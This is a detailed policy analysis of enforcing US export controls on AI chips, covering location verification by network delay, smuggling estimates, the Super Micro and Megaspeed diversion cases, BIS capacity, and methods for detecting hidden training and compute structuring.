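A chip smuggled from Johor to Shanghai can no longer reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur as fast as before. If the chip's key is still secret, the owner can only let it reply slowly or not at all. Slow replies widen the area where the chip could be, perhaps to the whole globe, which AI Frontiers describes as a possible red flag. If the chip doesn't reply, the owner has to explain why, and investigators can check most explanations. They can ask to see a chip that is supposedly broken, or ask who bought one that was supposedly sold. IAPS's design would require owners to report resales and retirements, so that an unexplained failure to reply stands out.

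Chips also stop replying because of ordinary faults or maintenance. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a site with 200 chips would lose about one a year. A single chip that stops replying hardly justifies a visit, but forty that stop on the same afternoon do, unless the owner gave notice of maintenance. A smuggler could take one chip a year from each site and blame hardware faults, but would need 500 cooperating sites to collect 500 chips in a year.

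Military and other sensitive data centres often have no connection to the outside world, and where that is so, a chip's failure to report is not evidence that anything is wrong. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that the Chip Security Act would let such sites comply with evidence from people instead of the hardware, through on-site audits or inventories, or through certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips.

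### How many false alarms would be too many

*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a 2025 critique of the Act published by Tech Policy Press, argued that the proposal did not match how chips are built, deployed and moved. The objection is strongest on false alarms, because a small error rate across many chips can produce more leads than BIS could follow up.

Suppose 100,000 exported chips are spread over 500 sites with 200 chips each, and landmarks time every site once a week. IAPS's design converts delay into distance with a curve that about 95 per cent of calibration measurements fit. Roughly one honest reading in twenty would then contradict the chip's registered address. Chips in the same building share a network route, so whole sites would tend to fail together:

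500 sites × 0.05 = 25 false alarms a week, or 1,300 a year.

These alarms would take up nearly all of the roughly 1,500 checks that BIS makes each year. If five of the 500 sites had shipped their chips to China that year, only about one visit in 260 would find anything. If BIS could spare a tenth of its checks for these leads, three false alarms a week would use up that share.

IAPS would repeat the measurement over hours or days and flag only a consistent pattern. If a site had to fail three separate readings in the same week, and each failure were independent, the number would fall to

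500 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.06 a week, or about three a year.

Five of the eight alarms in a year would then be real. Repeating the test helps with congestion, which comes and goes, but a site whose internet provider always sends local traffic through another country would fail every time. If ten of the 500 sites had this problem, BIS could visit each once and then place a landmark nearer to them.

The stricter limit, based on the speed of light in a vacuum, could cause 250 false alarms a week. IAPS estimates that honest machines might fail it more than half the time.

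### Checking a country and enforcing a limit

The distance between countries gives location checks a margin for error. IAPS illustrated this with public network measurements between Osaka, Tokyo and Shanghai. A signal from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka, so a chip in Tokyo could be up to 933 kilometres from an Osaka landmark. That is more than twice the true distance of about 400 kilometres, but it still excluded China. The 933-kilometre radius did reach North Korea, which IAPS dismissed because a chip there would be very unlikely to reply so quickly. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which allows up to 4,848 kilometres, so the chip could be in China and would need investigating.

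A limit built into a chip can stop it after a set number of operations, but only if the hardware protects the counter, the firmware that reads it, the circuit that halts the chip and the key that authorises more work. This protection has to last for years, possibly in a building that no inspector can enter. If someone defeats the limit, the chip works normally and nobody outside the building finds out. One bypass may also work on every chip of the same model, as with Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limit.

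Mistakes also do less harm in a location check. A false alarm may lead to an e-mail and perhaps a visit, while wrongly stopping a chip can halt a whole training run.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, as in nuclear inspections, rather than tamper-proof. A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has broken in but does not keep them out. This suits location checks, since BIS mainly needs to learn that something is wrong. It suits limits less well, because a visibly broken limit no longer restrains the chip. Someone also has to inspect the seal, which is possible in a data centre in Johor but not in one hidden in China.

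Location checks have less of an advantage against a capable state. IAPS thinks that enforcing export controls against large international companies requires "exceptionally secure" software or hardware, and that security must be provable against an opponent that doesn't mind being caught. An intelligence agency that could copy keys would defeat both location checks and licences. It might do more damage to location checks, because BIS would see normal replies from chips that had been moved and send its few inspectors elsewhere. CSET recommends adding a small number of physical inspections to the timing system. Some should be at randomly chosen sites, including those whose chips have passed every check, because only those visits could expose a copied key.

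Bill Foster, the congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, plans to propose a stricter measure in 2027 that covers more than location, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). It would require a licence to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. This would be offline licensing or something close to it.

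## Do inspections and audits find diverted chips?

Few exported chips are required to have location verification yet, so BIS and the chipmakers still rely mostly on paperwork, site visits and customer vetting. Known smuggling cases give some idea of how well these methods work, but they don't include chips whose diversion went undetected.

### How many chips get through

The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which concluded with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median of 660,000 would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

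Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the total from both ends. On the supply side, it added up the cases described in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to allow for undiscovered cases.

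Epoch's middle assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling has come to light, a rate it based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result depends heavily on this guess. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents from the listed cases really reached China:

| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
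| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | about 190,000 |

Epoch gives the top of its range as 80 per cent in the main text but 60 per cent in a footnote. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of the list, and neither has gone to trial. Epoch acknowledges that possibly none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

On the demand side, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one moves. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. At rough midpoints of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, the total is 120,000. Epoch thinks about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000. Its full simulation gave 169,000. Sellers' advertisements suggest a similar scale. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock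 of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data was patchy and probably unreliable.

The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents for the whole period. The methods are not fully independent, because the same chips can appear in an indictment and in a reporter's account of the Chinese market. Epoch averaged the two estimates, which it acknowledges narrows the range, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

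Nvidia gives a far smaller number. In October 2026 a spokesperson described diversion as "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Nvidia did not explain what this is a percentage of, though the spokesperson mentioned tens of millions of GPUs in approved countries.

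Both figures could be right, because Nvidia's covers only smuggling that has reached a court and Epoch's covers all of it. If 660,000 H100-equivalents is 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, the world total is about 22 million. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case specifically say that about $510 million worth of servers went to China. At Epoch's conversion rate for that case, this is roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.13 per cent of the world total. But export controls are meant to limit China's computing power, so the smuggled share of China's total is a better measure of whether they work. By Epoch's median estimate, that share is a third.

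### The checks and their weak points

Avellar and Grunewald rated the available checks against three kinds of smuggler: state-linked organisations with large budgets, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers set up to supply banned customers. A high rating means all three would find the check hard to evade, a medium rating means a sophisticated smuggler could evade it, and a low rating means a moderately well-funded smuggler could defeat it alone. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not test results.

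| Check | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Smugglers can forge papers and hide behind layers of companies |
| Fixed cameras in the data centre | Medium | Cheaper than a visit, but the owner may stage the scene or fake the video |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Unpredictable instructions make faking harder but not impossible |
| Site visit | High | An inspector can handle the machines |
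| Random return request | High | The owner must quickly produce a particular chip |
| Enhanced customer screening | Medium | It can uncover hidden owners before a sale but does nothing afterwards |
| Audit of the seller's screening | Medium | Sellers may not report the customers who need it |

They also gave a high rating to delay-based location verification.

An auditor traces documents by taking a random sample of chips and comparing the licence, invoice, shipping papers and warehouse receipts for each one. The trail often ends when a distributor sells to a foreign reseller, because BIS cannot easily demand the reseller's records. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for a later resale unless they knew the reseller meant to divert the chips.

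Records can reveal a crude scheme. Two people who ran ALX Solutions allegedly sent more than 20 shipments to freight forwarders in South-East Asia while companies in China and Hong Kong paid for them. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that American officials could not find the listed Singapore recipient of one $28.4 million shipment. A seller who compared the payments with the addresses would have had good reason to stop selling to the company.

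In enhanced screening, the seller collects the names of the customer's owners, directors and major shareholders, checks them against government lists, and searches commercial databases for hidden links. The seller could also ask whether the order makes sense for the customer's business. In a Florida case, prosecutors say two men set up a fake property company in Tampa as a front for shipping Nvidia GPUs to China (Fortune, 2026). According to prosecutors, 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, went to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two later attempts.

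Sellers also have a legal reason to ask. In a June 2026 letter to Nvidia, posted by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted guidance that ignoring damaging information can count against a company in an enforcement case. Screening is weaker against a front company with a plausible business, such as a cloud provider.

Weapons inspectors already use fixed cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps them in tamper-indicating containers at nuclear sites. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in a data centre within view of another, so that anyone who blocks one appears on the other. They also warn against relying on inspections of declared sites, since the IAEA did so in the 1980s and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Smugglers do not declare the data centre in China that receives the chips, so inspectors can only notice that chips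 are missing from the approved one.

Under a random return request, BIS would name a chip by its serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or similar office. This works well against large-scale diversion. If a company had sent 80 per cent of its chips to China, there is a less than 1 per cent chance that three random requests would all name chips it still had. If it had sent 5 per cent, 20 requests would miss the diversion about 36 per cent of the time.

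The short deadline is supposed to show that the chip was already in the country. But a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a well-organised smuggler might be able to bring back one chip in time. Repeated requests would make this expensive and risky. Avellar and Grunewald call the burden of removing a chip small, based on A100 and H100 servers, but a Blackwell rack links 72 chips, so removing one would probably disrupt more work.

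Site visits rely on sampling too. If a tenth of the chips are missing and an inspector checks 30 random serial numbers, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 96 per cent. If only one in a hundred is missing, the chance falls to 26 per cent. These figures assume that each serial number belongs to the machine that carries it, but smugglers have faked serial numbers. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, cited a December 2024 investigation by The Information in written testimony to the House science committee. The investigation found that smugglers who learned of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

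Chipmakers' visits can also fail. Epoch AI quotes a press report that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation of a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company because the order was so large. Epoch counts 2,400 chips from that order as diverted, so the visit does not seem to have stopped the deal.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors say a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that people in the scheme repackaged servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. They trace $510 million worth to China, all shipped between late April and mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

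A Commerce Department officer went to inspect the remaining stock that December. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, prosecutors say the servers had already gone to China. A contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, allegedly helped another broker fill a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

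Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts covering export violations, smuggling, fraud against the government and obstruction. His plea establishes part of the case, but it does not prove every detail in the indictment or anything about the other two men. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has not pleaded guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant. According to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, the company said in August that an independent review had found its current senior managers did not know of the scheme. Prosecutors say the defendants also tried to deceive the company's auditors.

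It is unclear what first made officials suspicious. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the buyer long before prosecutors made the case public, so the investigation may have begun before the December visit. It is also unclear whether the dummies fooled the officer. The visit came seven months after the largest shipments that prosecutors describe, so at best it could have shown that the servers were gone.

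The inspector could have asked staff to plug in ten randomly chosen servers and produce a signed report from each chip. Dummy servers could not have produced these reports. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using this method, known as attestation, as a stronger check after sampling serial numbers. The size of the order was a simpler clue because, according to the indictment, the buyer had nowhere to store or use the quantities it was buying. An inspector who knew the total could have noticed this without checking serial numbers.

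### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its founding in 2023, and its original parent was the Chinese games company 7Road, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Straits Times, *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Auditors reviewing Nvidia's screening would presumably have checked how much Nvidia could have learned about Megaspeed's owners in four days.

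The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. By 5 December 2026 neither department had announced charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

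Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding and November 2025. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 in Megaspeed's equipment. Epoch AI uses the difference of 50,000. This gap is a strong reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling, since some chips might have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not count.

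Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed did not cut off its supply either. In *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Bloomberg traced $787 million of later imports. At the average price Megaspeed had paid before, that would buy about 23,000 GPUs. Server makers and distributors also sell Nvidia's chips, so a ban by Nvidia may not reach every seller.

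On 25 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had taken place. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell had accused Commerce of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings. The department had known enough to visit the company 17 months earlier. An investigator may have reasons to wait, such as protecting evidence for a prosecution, but the company was free to buy from others in the meantime.

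Chris McGuire, who opposes chip sales to China, argued that Megaspeed's listing would have little effect because it lacked a designation extending it to chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagreed, since a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. On that reading, the listing matters because BIS will refuse Megaspeed's licence applications by default.

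The strongest physical evidence in the affair comes from a loan filing. In November 2026 Shanghai Shuoyao, a company, offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre as collateral for 96 million yuan. Reporters looked up the rack's serial number, which was in the filing, in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built it. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it.

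Another company at the same site received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The customs papers listed the goods as "storage chassis", but the unit price of about $264,000 was in the range for servers with Nvidia's Hopper chips. At that price the shipment held about 42 units.

Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and describes the relationship as ordinary commercial cooperation. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted the equipment, but the filings show that restricted chips are in Shanghai and that Chinese lenders accept them as collateral.

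### Lava's scan

Lava, an Israeli security firm, found signs of controlled chips without visiting a site or reviewing documents. Many data centres monitor their GPUs with an Nvidia tool called DCGM Exporter, and some operators leave its pages open to the internet without a password. On 22 October 2026, Lava reported finding 4,724 Nvidia GPUs through these open pages, at internet addresses that databases place in China, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The pages listed each chip's model and unique identifier.

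The total includes 1,156 RTX 4090 gaming cards, which the United States has restricted only since 2023, and 160 of a version that Nvidia made for China, so some of the chips may have been exported legally. The 374 Blackwell-generation GPUs are more suspicious. Most of them were in groups of eight, as in data-centre servers, and they included 32 B300s, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips. The Information linked the B300s' addresses to China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, but the chips might belong to a customer, since carriers also connect other companies to the internet.

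Lava also warned that an address can appear to be in China because traffic passes through a proxy or private network there, while the hardware sits elsewhere, and that the finding does not establish that anyone broke export rules. The scan could detect only machines whose operators had left the tool open, so nobody can use it to estimate how many controlled chips are in China.

The identifiers could settle some of these doubts. Nvidia presumably knows which server maker received each chip, and the server maker should know who bought the machine. If the first buyer of a B300 was in Malaysia and was required to keep it there, BIS could question that buyer.

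### Whether a location check would have caught them

Timed replies would have helped more in some of these cases than in others, as the table shows. This assumes that the chips had the feature and that the owners had not extracted the chips' keys.

| Case | What exposed it | Would a location check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Unclear; BIS had put a hold on shipments before the charges | Perhaps not at first, because the buyer said the servers were in storage, where they would be switched off |
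| Megaspeed's missing GPUs | Commerce's monitoring; later, journalists comparing imports with Nvidia's count | Yes, if officials expected replies from all 136,000 |
| Blackwell rack in Shanghai | A loan filing, which journalists found | Yes, when it failed to reply from its approved site |
| Lava's GPUs | Monitoring pages left open to the internet | Yes for chips registered elsewhere, but not for gaming cards |
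| Florida property company | Unclear; law enforcement stopped two later attempts | Probably not, because A100s predate Nvidia's confidential computing and an American buyer might not appear in an export register |

BIS could easily remove the Super Micro excuse by requiring owners to report chips in storage and switch them on by a certain date, or show them working to an inspector. The Florida case is harder because the sale looked domestic. A register would have to start at the factory, because one that started at the border would miss chips bought inside the United States.

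Location checks do not work on goods in transit, but officials have reportedly hidden tracking devices in suspect shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that smugglers know about the trackers and look for them. In one case, a suspect told others to "pay attention to see if there is a tracker on it."

No routine audit is known to have first exposed any of the large cases. Commerce says its own monitoring identified Megaspeed, while journalists and Lava worked from trade records, loan filings and unsecured software. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company records to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. But public cases understate what audits achieve, because smuggling deterred by a visit goes unreported and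 BIS does not publish the results of every check.

### BIS's staff and budget

The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, about a tenth of the value of the GPUs that Megaspeed alone imported. BIS must use its budget to license and police all controlled goods, from machine tools to chemicals. Avellar and Grunewald think the money would not fully close the resource gap, and they also blame outdated technology.

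There seems to be no public figure for how many BIS employees inspect chip sites. The agency makes roughly 1,500 checks a year on all goods, which is an upper limit on the chip inspections it can do now. Grunewald's proposal for private auditors assumed 70 visits a month for every million chips, or 840 a year. At that rate, covering one million chips would take more than half of BIS's present checks, and covering five million would take 4,200 visits, nearly three times the present total. The number of chips BIS would need to inspect is uncertain, because Nvidia's tens of millions of GPUs abroad probably include many gaming cards.

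There have also been few criminal cases. The two departments say prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration. These cases take a long time. The Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment, and charges came 29 months later. By then, the diverted servers could have been in use for more than a year.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that sellers upload customer reports to a BIS system that automatically compares them with licences and shipping records, so that staff could focus on the mismatches. Such a system could also have compared Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's equipment, if BIS had required Nvidia to submit that count.

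## Can anyone tell what an exported system is used for?

A chip can be in its approved building and still serve a banned user or purpose. Export terms often restrict both users and purposes, but Alvarez & Marsal, KAUST's outside compliance consultant, concedes that verifying end use is "only partially solved".

### Where knowledge of the user runs out

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 2,000 H100s to a start-up in Seoul, which runs a translation model on them. A software company in Singapore builds the model into its own product, and one of its subscribers is a Shanghai engineering firm that designs missile parts. The data centre knows the start-up's name, its bank and how many chips it uses. The start-up knows the Singapore company as a paying customer and might not keep copies of the documents it translates. The Singapore company has the subscriber's name but little reason to ask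 what the firm makes, so only the firm knows what the translations are for.

Alvarez & Marsal calls this "vicarious use" and says it is hard to observe in real time. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by calling other software, make the chain longer. One company's agent may call a tool run by a second company and a model run by a third, so each company's logs record only part of the task. The firm lists this among the field's unsolved problems.

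BIS's November 2026 rule covers indirect customers like the Shanghai firm, but it is not obvious how a data centre should count the chips they use. If a twentieth of the start-up's requests come from Chinese companies, the data centre could count a twentieth of the 2,000 chips, or 1.6 million TPP. It could also count all of them, because they all serve Chinese companies some of the time. That would be 31.6 million TPP, well over the 12 million threshold.

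Katten warns that an opaque reseller or broker can trigger the licence requirement even in an allied country, and advises operators to get written statements from customers about their uses, including model training. A false statement gives the operator grounds to end the contract, but someone has to discover that it is false. The table lists the ways an operator or auditor could find out.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | What the customer gives up |
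|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the stated use with the customer's business | A company with no evident need for so much computing | A front company in a plausible trade | Little, since many of the records are public |
| Auditing how much computing each customer received | Large users and sudden growth | The purpose, and computing rented elsewhere | Bills and allocation logs |
| Watching network traffic | Heavy exchanges with other sites | The content, if the customer encrypts it | Whom it exchanges data with, and how much |
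| Measuring power and chip activity | Whether the chips are training a model | What the model is for | Its pattern of work, and possibly more |
| Reading inputs and outputs | Often the purpose itself | Requests that look harmless one at a time | The secrecy of everything it sends |
| Attesting the program | Which program ran | What people do with the results | The identity of its software |

### Business checks and computing audits

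In the business comparison that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the customer declares its line of business, the work it plans to run and where it will run it. An auditor with local knowledge then compares the declaration with company registers, annual reports and financial statements. A biology laboratory with unusually high computing use would stand out. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method low, because a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business explains heavy use. They would also apply it only to customers above a certain size, to limit the burden on exporters and cloud providers. This threshold could miss weapons development, which may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

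A compute provisioning audit measures what the provider actually supplied. Twice a year the provider would report a total for each customer to BIS or an accredited auditor, with billing and usage records as evidence. The calculation is:

operations = chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

For 600 H100s running for 30 days at a third of their peak speed, the total is

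990 × 10¹² × ⅓ × 2.59 × 10⁶ × 600 ≈ 5 × 10²³ operations.

A provider that cannot measure utilisation would have to assume a figure. If it assumed one-third and the customer's utilisation was two-thirds, the report would show half the true total.

Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits medium and fairly invasive. They wrote before the November rule, with possible future limits on cloud sales in mind, but a customer's total operations don't show whether it exceeded the limit BIS chose. Six hundred H100s running for 60 days can do the same amount of work as 1,200 running for 30 days, but only the 1,200 exceed 12 million TPP. To check compliance, an auditor would need to know the most chips each customer had at once.

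### One customer and four providers

Suppose a Shanghai company wants 2,400 H100s, which total about 38 million TPP, three times the threshold. If it rents 600 from each of four unconnected providers, each rental falls below the threshold. The older control on renting more than half of a site does not apply either, because each provider has at least 5,000 chips.

| Provider's location | Who signs the contract | TPP supplied | What the provider knows |
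|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The Shanghai company | 9.5 million | It has a Chinese customer below the threshold |
| Japan | The company's Singapore subsidiary | 9.5 million | It has a Singapore customer, with a Chinese parent if it traces the ownership |
| Germany | A Korean start-up training a model for the company | 9.5 million | It has a Korean customer, unless the start-up says more |
| Norway | A reseller with dozens of clients | 9.5 million | It has a reseller |

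Each provider could investigate its customer perfectly and still find nothing above the threshold, because the rule counts data centres together only if they are linked, and these four share no network. If the Shanghai company used its own software to train one model across all four, BIS might argue that the company had linked them, though the providers would not necessarily know. BIS can also require a licence by telling a supplier directly that particular chips pose an unacceptable risk, as National Law Review explains, but it would first have to learn about the four contracts.

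If the providers pooled their records, the Malaysian and Japanese figures alone would total 19 million TPP. This works only if the Japanese provider has traced the subsidiary to its parent, but nobody would need to work out the German or Norwegian arrangements.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this kind of splitting to breaking up bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit. They think regulators could detect it if cloud providers verified their customers and reported large jobs to a central body, using codes in place of names. Providers already record much of this data to run their equipment and bill customers. Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers can train the most advanced models. That assumption does not help with the November threshold, because much smaller companies can rent out 600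 H100s, so many more providers, in many countries, would have to report. The codes would also have to identify the parent company, or the Shanghai company and its subsidiary would appear as two customers.

They aim to delay evaders. They expect a developer to want a new model within about 18 months, and count a method as effective if it forces an evader to take three years or more. The November threshold does not impose that delay, because a customer with 700 H100s from one provider (about 11 million TPP) could perform 10²⁵ operations in roughly 500 days without splitting the workload.

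Network traffic could give the four providers some evidence of joint training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests monitoring how much data a group of chips exchanges and with which internet addresses. If the four groups trained a 70-billion-weight model together and each sent 140 gigabytes of updates every 38 minutes, each would average about 60 megabytes a second. That is about thirty times the rate at which a chatbot sends text when serving 10,000 people at once. But a film studio moving footage could produce similar traffic, and the customer could make the pattern less clear by sending updates less often. According to the paper, detection would probably be difficult unless providers share information.

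*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more optimistic about tracing payments. It estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, under the limits of a proposed international agreement, would cost about $441 million, which leaves investigators many purchases to trace. Rental payments would be harder to trace. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the Shanghai company could run its 2,400 chips for 146 days, long enough for 10²⁵ operations, for about $17 million. Each provider would receive a little over $4 million, an unremarkable sum for a cloud company. Investigators might still trace the payments to the same company's bank accounts, but none of the four providers could see that connection.

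### Telling training from other work

A provider that doesn't know the final customer can still try to work out what kind of job the chips are doing. Training repeats three phases: a forward pass that produces an answer, a backward pass that works out how each weight contributed to the error, and an optimizer update that changes the weights. Answering users, known as inference, needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

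*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cited classifiers that told AI jobs apart with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using records of more than 3,000 jobs. The users who ran those jobs were not trying to disguise them. Two studies from 2026 tested what happens when users do.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia's software already reports, such as power, temperature and memory use, to detect AI training. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and retrained their classifier to catch the disguised runs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a GPU's power cable to measure changes in the current. They worked with 17 open models, each with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

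| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Once a second | 10 million times a second |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs together | One H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs | 1,610 recordings of five seconds each |
| What the classifier had to decide | Training or not | Training, inference or non-AI work |
| Main accuracy figure | 98.2% | 97% |
| Training caught under a disguise new to the classifier | 95.2% on average | At least 99% for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth |
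| Toughest case | 43–87% when the evader had studied the classifier | At least 98% for the fourth disguise, after adding a special rule |

In Rahman and Tajdari's main test, the classifier labelled about 3 per cent of the samples from other work as training. A provider that checked 1,000 non-training jobs once each would wrongly suspect about 30. It could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more real training.

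The classifier relied partly on windows of five seconds or longer, so one of Rahman and Tajdari's evaders ran four seconds of training across the boundary between two windows, filling less than half of each. After they retrained the classifier on examples of each trick, it caught every one. Training spread over several GPUs was harder to hide than training on one, because the traffic between chips gave the classifier more evidence.

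In the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect, the evader trained only a small add-on to the model, in short bursts hidden among ordinary answers. They detected it by the brief dip in power during the optimizer update. Their four disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so an evader would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish on schedule.

How far these results can be trusted depends on who is cheating. If a customer is deceiving an honest provider, the software method is usable now, because the provider normally controls the machine that collects the readings. A data centre owner trying to deceive BIS, however, could replay readings recorded during a legitimate job. Rahman and Tajdari say that their method would then need tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring program. An outside probe avoids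 this weakness, but an inspector has to install it and make sure it stays in place. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a third approach, for cases where neither the chip nor its server is trustworthy, which infers how busy a GPU is from changes in how long computations and memory access take.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expressed doubt in 2024 that power readings could reliably classify work when a government was determined to cheat. It suggested the task might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples from the site. The 2026 results are more encouraging, but Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one GPU, and neither study tested its method against an intelligence agency trying to defeat it.

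Even a perfect classifier would identify only the kind of computation, not its purpose. Training a model to read X-rays and training one to guide missiles both use backward passes, and a missile designer who queries a finished model is not training anything. Classification would be most useful for enforcing a limit on large training runs. The November rule has no such limit and counts computing power supplied to Chinese companies for almost any purpose.

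### When the operator cannot read the work

A system's inputs and outputs are the most direct evidence of what it is used for. A company that runs its own model can screen them, as Anthropic does, but a company that only rents out chips does not normally collect its customers' code or data. Alvarez & Marsal notes that inspecting either would conflict with customer confidentiality, EU data protection law and Gulf rules on where data must stay.

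Confidential computing makes this conflict worse because it stops the data centre's own staff from reading what runs in the protected part of the processor. A licence could therefore require an operator to keep weapons work off its chips while customers pay it to make their work unreadable. Alvarez & Marsal says the operator remains responsible for who gets access, how much computing they receive and how they use it. The operator can still control access and the amount of computing, but to monitor use it has to rely on outside signs such as power use and network traffic.

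Power measurements can also compromise privacy. Rahman and Tajdari describe their once-a-second readings as privacy-preserving because they include no data, code or weights. More frequent measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text. They also found that their classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements, about 39,000 a second, so an auditor could record at that lower rate and hold less data that might leak.

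Attestation can partly show what a system is used for, because it identifies the program without exposing the data. Suppose a hospital wants to use a medical model on rented chips. A reviewer whom the hospital and the operator both trust examines the program and the model's weights, and records a digest of each. The operator lets the job run only if the machine's signed report matches those digests, and the hospital then sends its records encrypted. The operator learns that an approved medical model is running but learns nothing about the patients.

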